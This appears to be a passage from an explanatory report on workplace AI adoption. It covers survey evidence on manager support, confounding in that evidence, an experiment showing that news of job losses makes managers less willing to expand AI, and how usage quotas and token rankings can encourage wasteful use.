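Gallup's February 2026 survey asked employees whose organisations provide AI about their working conditions. Kemp gives the share who used AI at least a few times a week:

| Statement | Strongly agreed | Did not strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports AI use | 78% | 44% |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
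| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that only 36% of employees in such organisations strongly agreed that their manager supported AI. If a manager's support caused the whole 34-point difference, persuading the other managers to support it would be one of the most effective things a company could do.

But the difference could arise even if managers had no influence at all. Suppose a company has 50 office workers, 80% of whom use AI frequently, and 50 warehouse workers, 30% of whom do. Managers support AI for 40 of the office workers but only 10 of the warehouse workers, because it is more useful in an office:

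| | Manager supports AI | Manager does not |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers who use AI frequently | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Warehouse workers who use AI frequently | 3 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| All frequent users | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The totals differ by 30 points even though support makes no difference to either kind of worker. AI use could also lead to reports of support. A manager may start to support AI after seeing the team use it well, and an employee who uses it every day is more likely to notice the manager's support. Humlum and Vestergaard could check for this in Denmark using colleagues' reports, but Gallup's figures come from the same person's answers about both support and use.

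Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed answers from more than 30,000 American employees in Gallup's panel since 2023. Those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week than others of similar age, education and background. Employees who received useful feedback at work were more likely to say there was such a strategy. Makridis, who works at Gallup, suggests that people judge whether there is a strategy more by how their manager talks to them than by official announcements. If so, a memo from the chief executive may achieve little unless managers explain what it means for their teams.

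### What managers do after hearing about job losses

Managers can also hold AI back. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of football factories in Pakistan. Workers there misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and the owners did not adopt it. An office manager who fears for the team could likewise falsely report that an AI pilot had gone badly.

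Merritt and colleagues showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, all around two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it can replace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to expand AI use in their team and to argue for it within their organisation.

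The video about replacing workers lowered both ratings by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, when normally about half would. It also made them plan to employ slightly fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not planning to hire people in place of AI. They seem to have become more cautious about changing anything, and managers who had expected to hire more staff cut back their AI plans most.

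The productivity video had no clear effect on average, perhaps because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. But it made managers whose teams rarely used AI about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for the technology. The Danish workers who read how much time ChatGPT could save hardly changed their plans.

The managers were assigned videos at random, so the videos caused the differences in their answers. But they answered within minutes of watching, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The effect could weaken once managers are back at work with colleagues and targets to think about, or strengthen if they keep reading about layoffs.

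### Arguments for and against requiring AI use

A company can pressure employees to use AI by setting a quota, publishing a ranking or counting AI use in performance reviews. A requirement could remove some of the reasons for holding back. If everyone in a department has to draft reports with AI, using it no longer suggests that someone is lazy or unsure of their work. People who would never have tried the tool also get some experience of it. The sceptical support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study missed that experience because they ignored their AI assistant.

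The trouble is that a target usually counts use, because results are harder to measure. Suppose an employee has ten tasks a week. AI would save 30 minutes on four of them, waste 10 minutes on three and waste 20 minutes on the other three. The employee dislikes being seen to use AI as much as losing 40 minutes of work, and so never uses it. The table shows what happens when a requirement removes that embarrassment and adds a reward, such as a better performance rating, that the employee values as highly as some minutes of work:

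| | Tasks done with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement, use is embarrassing | 0 | 0 minutes |
| Embarrassment gone, no reward | 4 | 120 minutes |
| Reward worth 15 minutes per task | 7 | 90 minutes |
| Reward worth 25 minutes per task | 10 | 30 minutes |

Making AI acceptable without rewarding its use gives the best result. Rewards raise use further, but only on tasks where AI wastes time. A manager who looked only at the second column would think the largest reward worked best.

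Gong and colleagues studied a company with a monthly quota of 200 queries per employee, and it shows signs of this. At the average rate of repeated and irrelevant queries there, an employee who just met the quota would have wasted about 62 queries.

Rankings can encourage waste on a larger scale. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report in *Fortune* about a dashboard of AI use at Meta, which counted *tokens*, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. In 30 days, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top-ranked person averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that person's use could have cost more than $1.4 million. The total does not show whether the work was worth the money, because an engineer whose agent fixes a fault at the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one whose agent fails all night.

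Company decisions can also make usage figures misleading even when there is no usage target. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended, the company announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and directed them to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out the weeks that followed because engineers who had to switch would have looked as if they had chosen to.

Poor AI output can also waste colleagues' time. Suppose an employee under pressure to use AI has a chatbot write a long report in 20 minutes, instead of writing a short one in an hour. The employee saves 40 minutes. If five colleagues each need an extra 15 minutes to find the useful parts and check the facts, they lose 75 minutes in total, and the company loses 35 minutes overall. The employee's own record would show only the saving. The Microsoft 365 Copilot study could not have detected such a loss, because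 the researchers saw how long people worked but not what they wrote.

A company can also require employees to use AI in a particular way, as Gap did in the joint exercise before its afternoon training. Farach and colleagues had pairs of employees write a one-page plan for adopting AI. In the morning, pairs could use Copilot however they liked. In the afternoon, pairs had to meet on Teams, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

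| | Free to choose | Required procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that handed in a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

The AI model that graded the plans tended to give longer ones higher scores, which explains some of the gap. Accounting for length reduces it from 5.0 points to 3.3. Afternoon tiredness may explain some of the rest, but it would have to be unusually severe to explain all of it. Of the 165 people who reported what had happened, 77 could not follow the procedure because they never managed to meet their partner online. Even the pairs that followed it scored lower than the morning pairs, perhaps because the procedure used up time they needed for writing, or because Copilot had too little information about their work to produce a good draft.

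Pressure to use AI may also be harder on people who do not know what their employer wants from it. Makridis found that in organisations without a clear AI strategy, frequent users reported 0.12 standard deviations more burnout than non-users. Among people who had changed jobs, the difference was 0.27 without a clear strategy and almost zero with one. People who are already overworked may turn to AI for relief, so frequent use may not have caused the burnout. But if an employer sets a quota without saying which tasks AI is for, each employee has to work that out alone.
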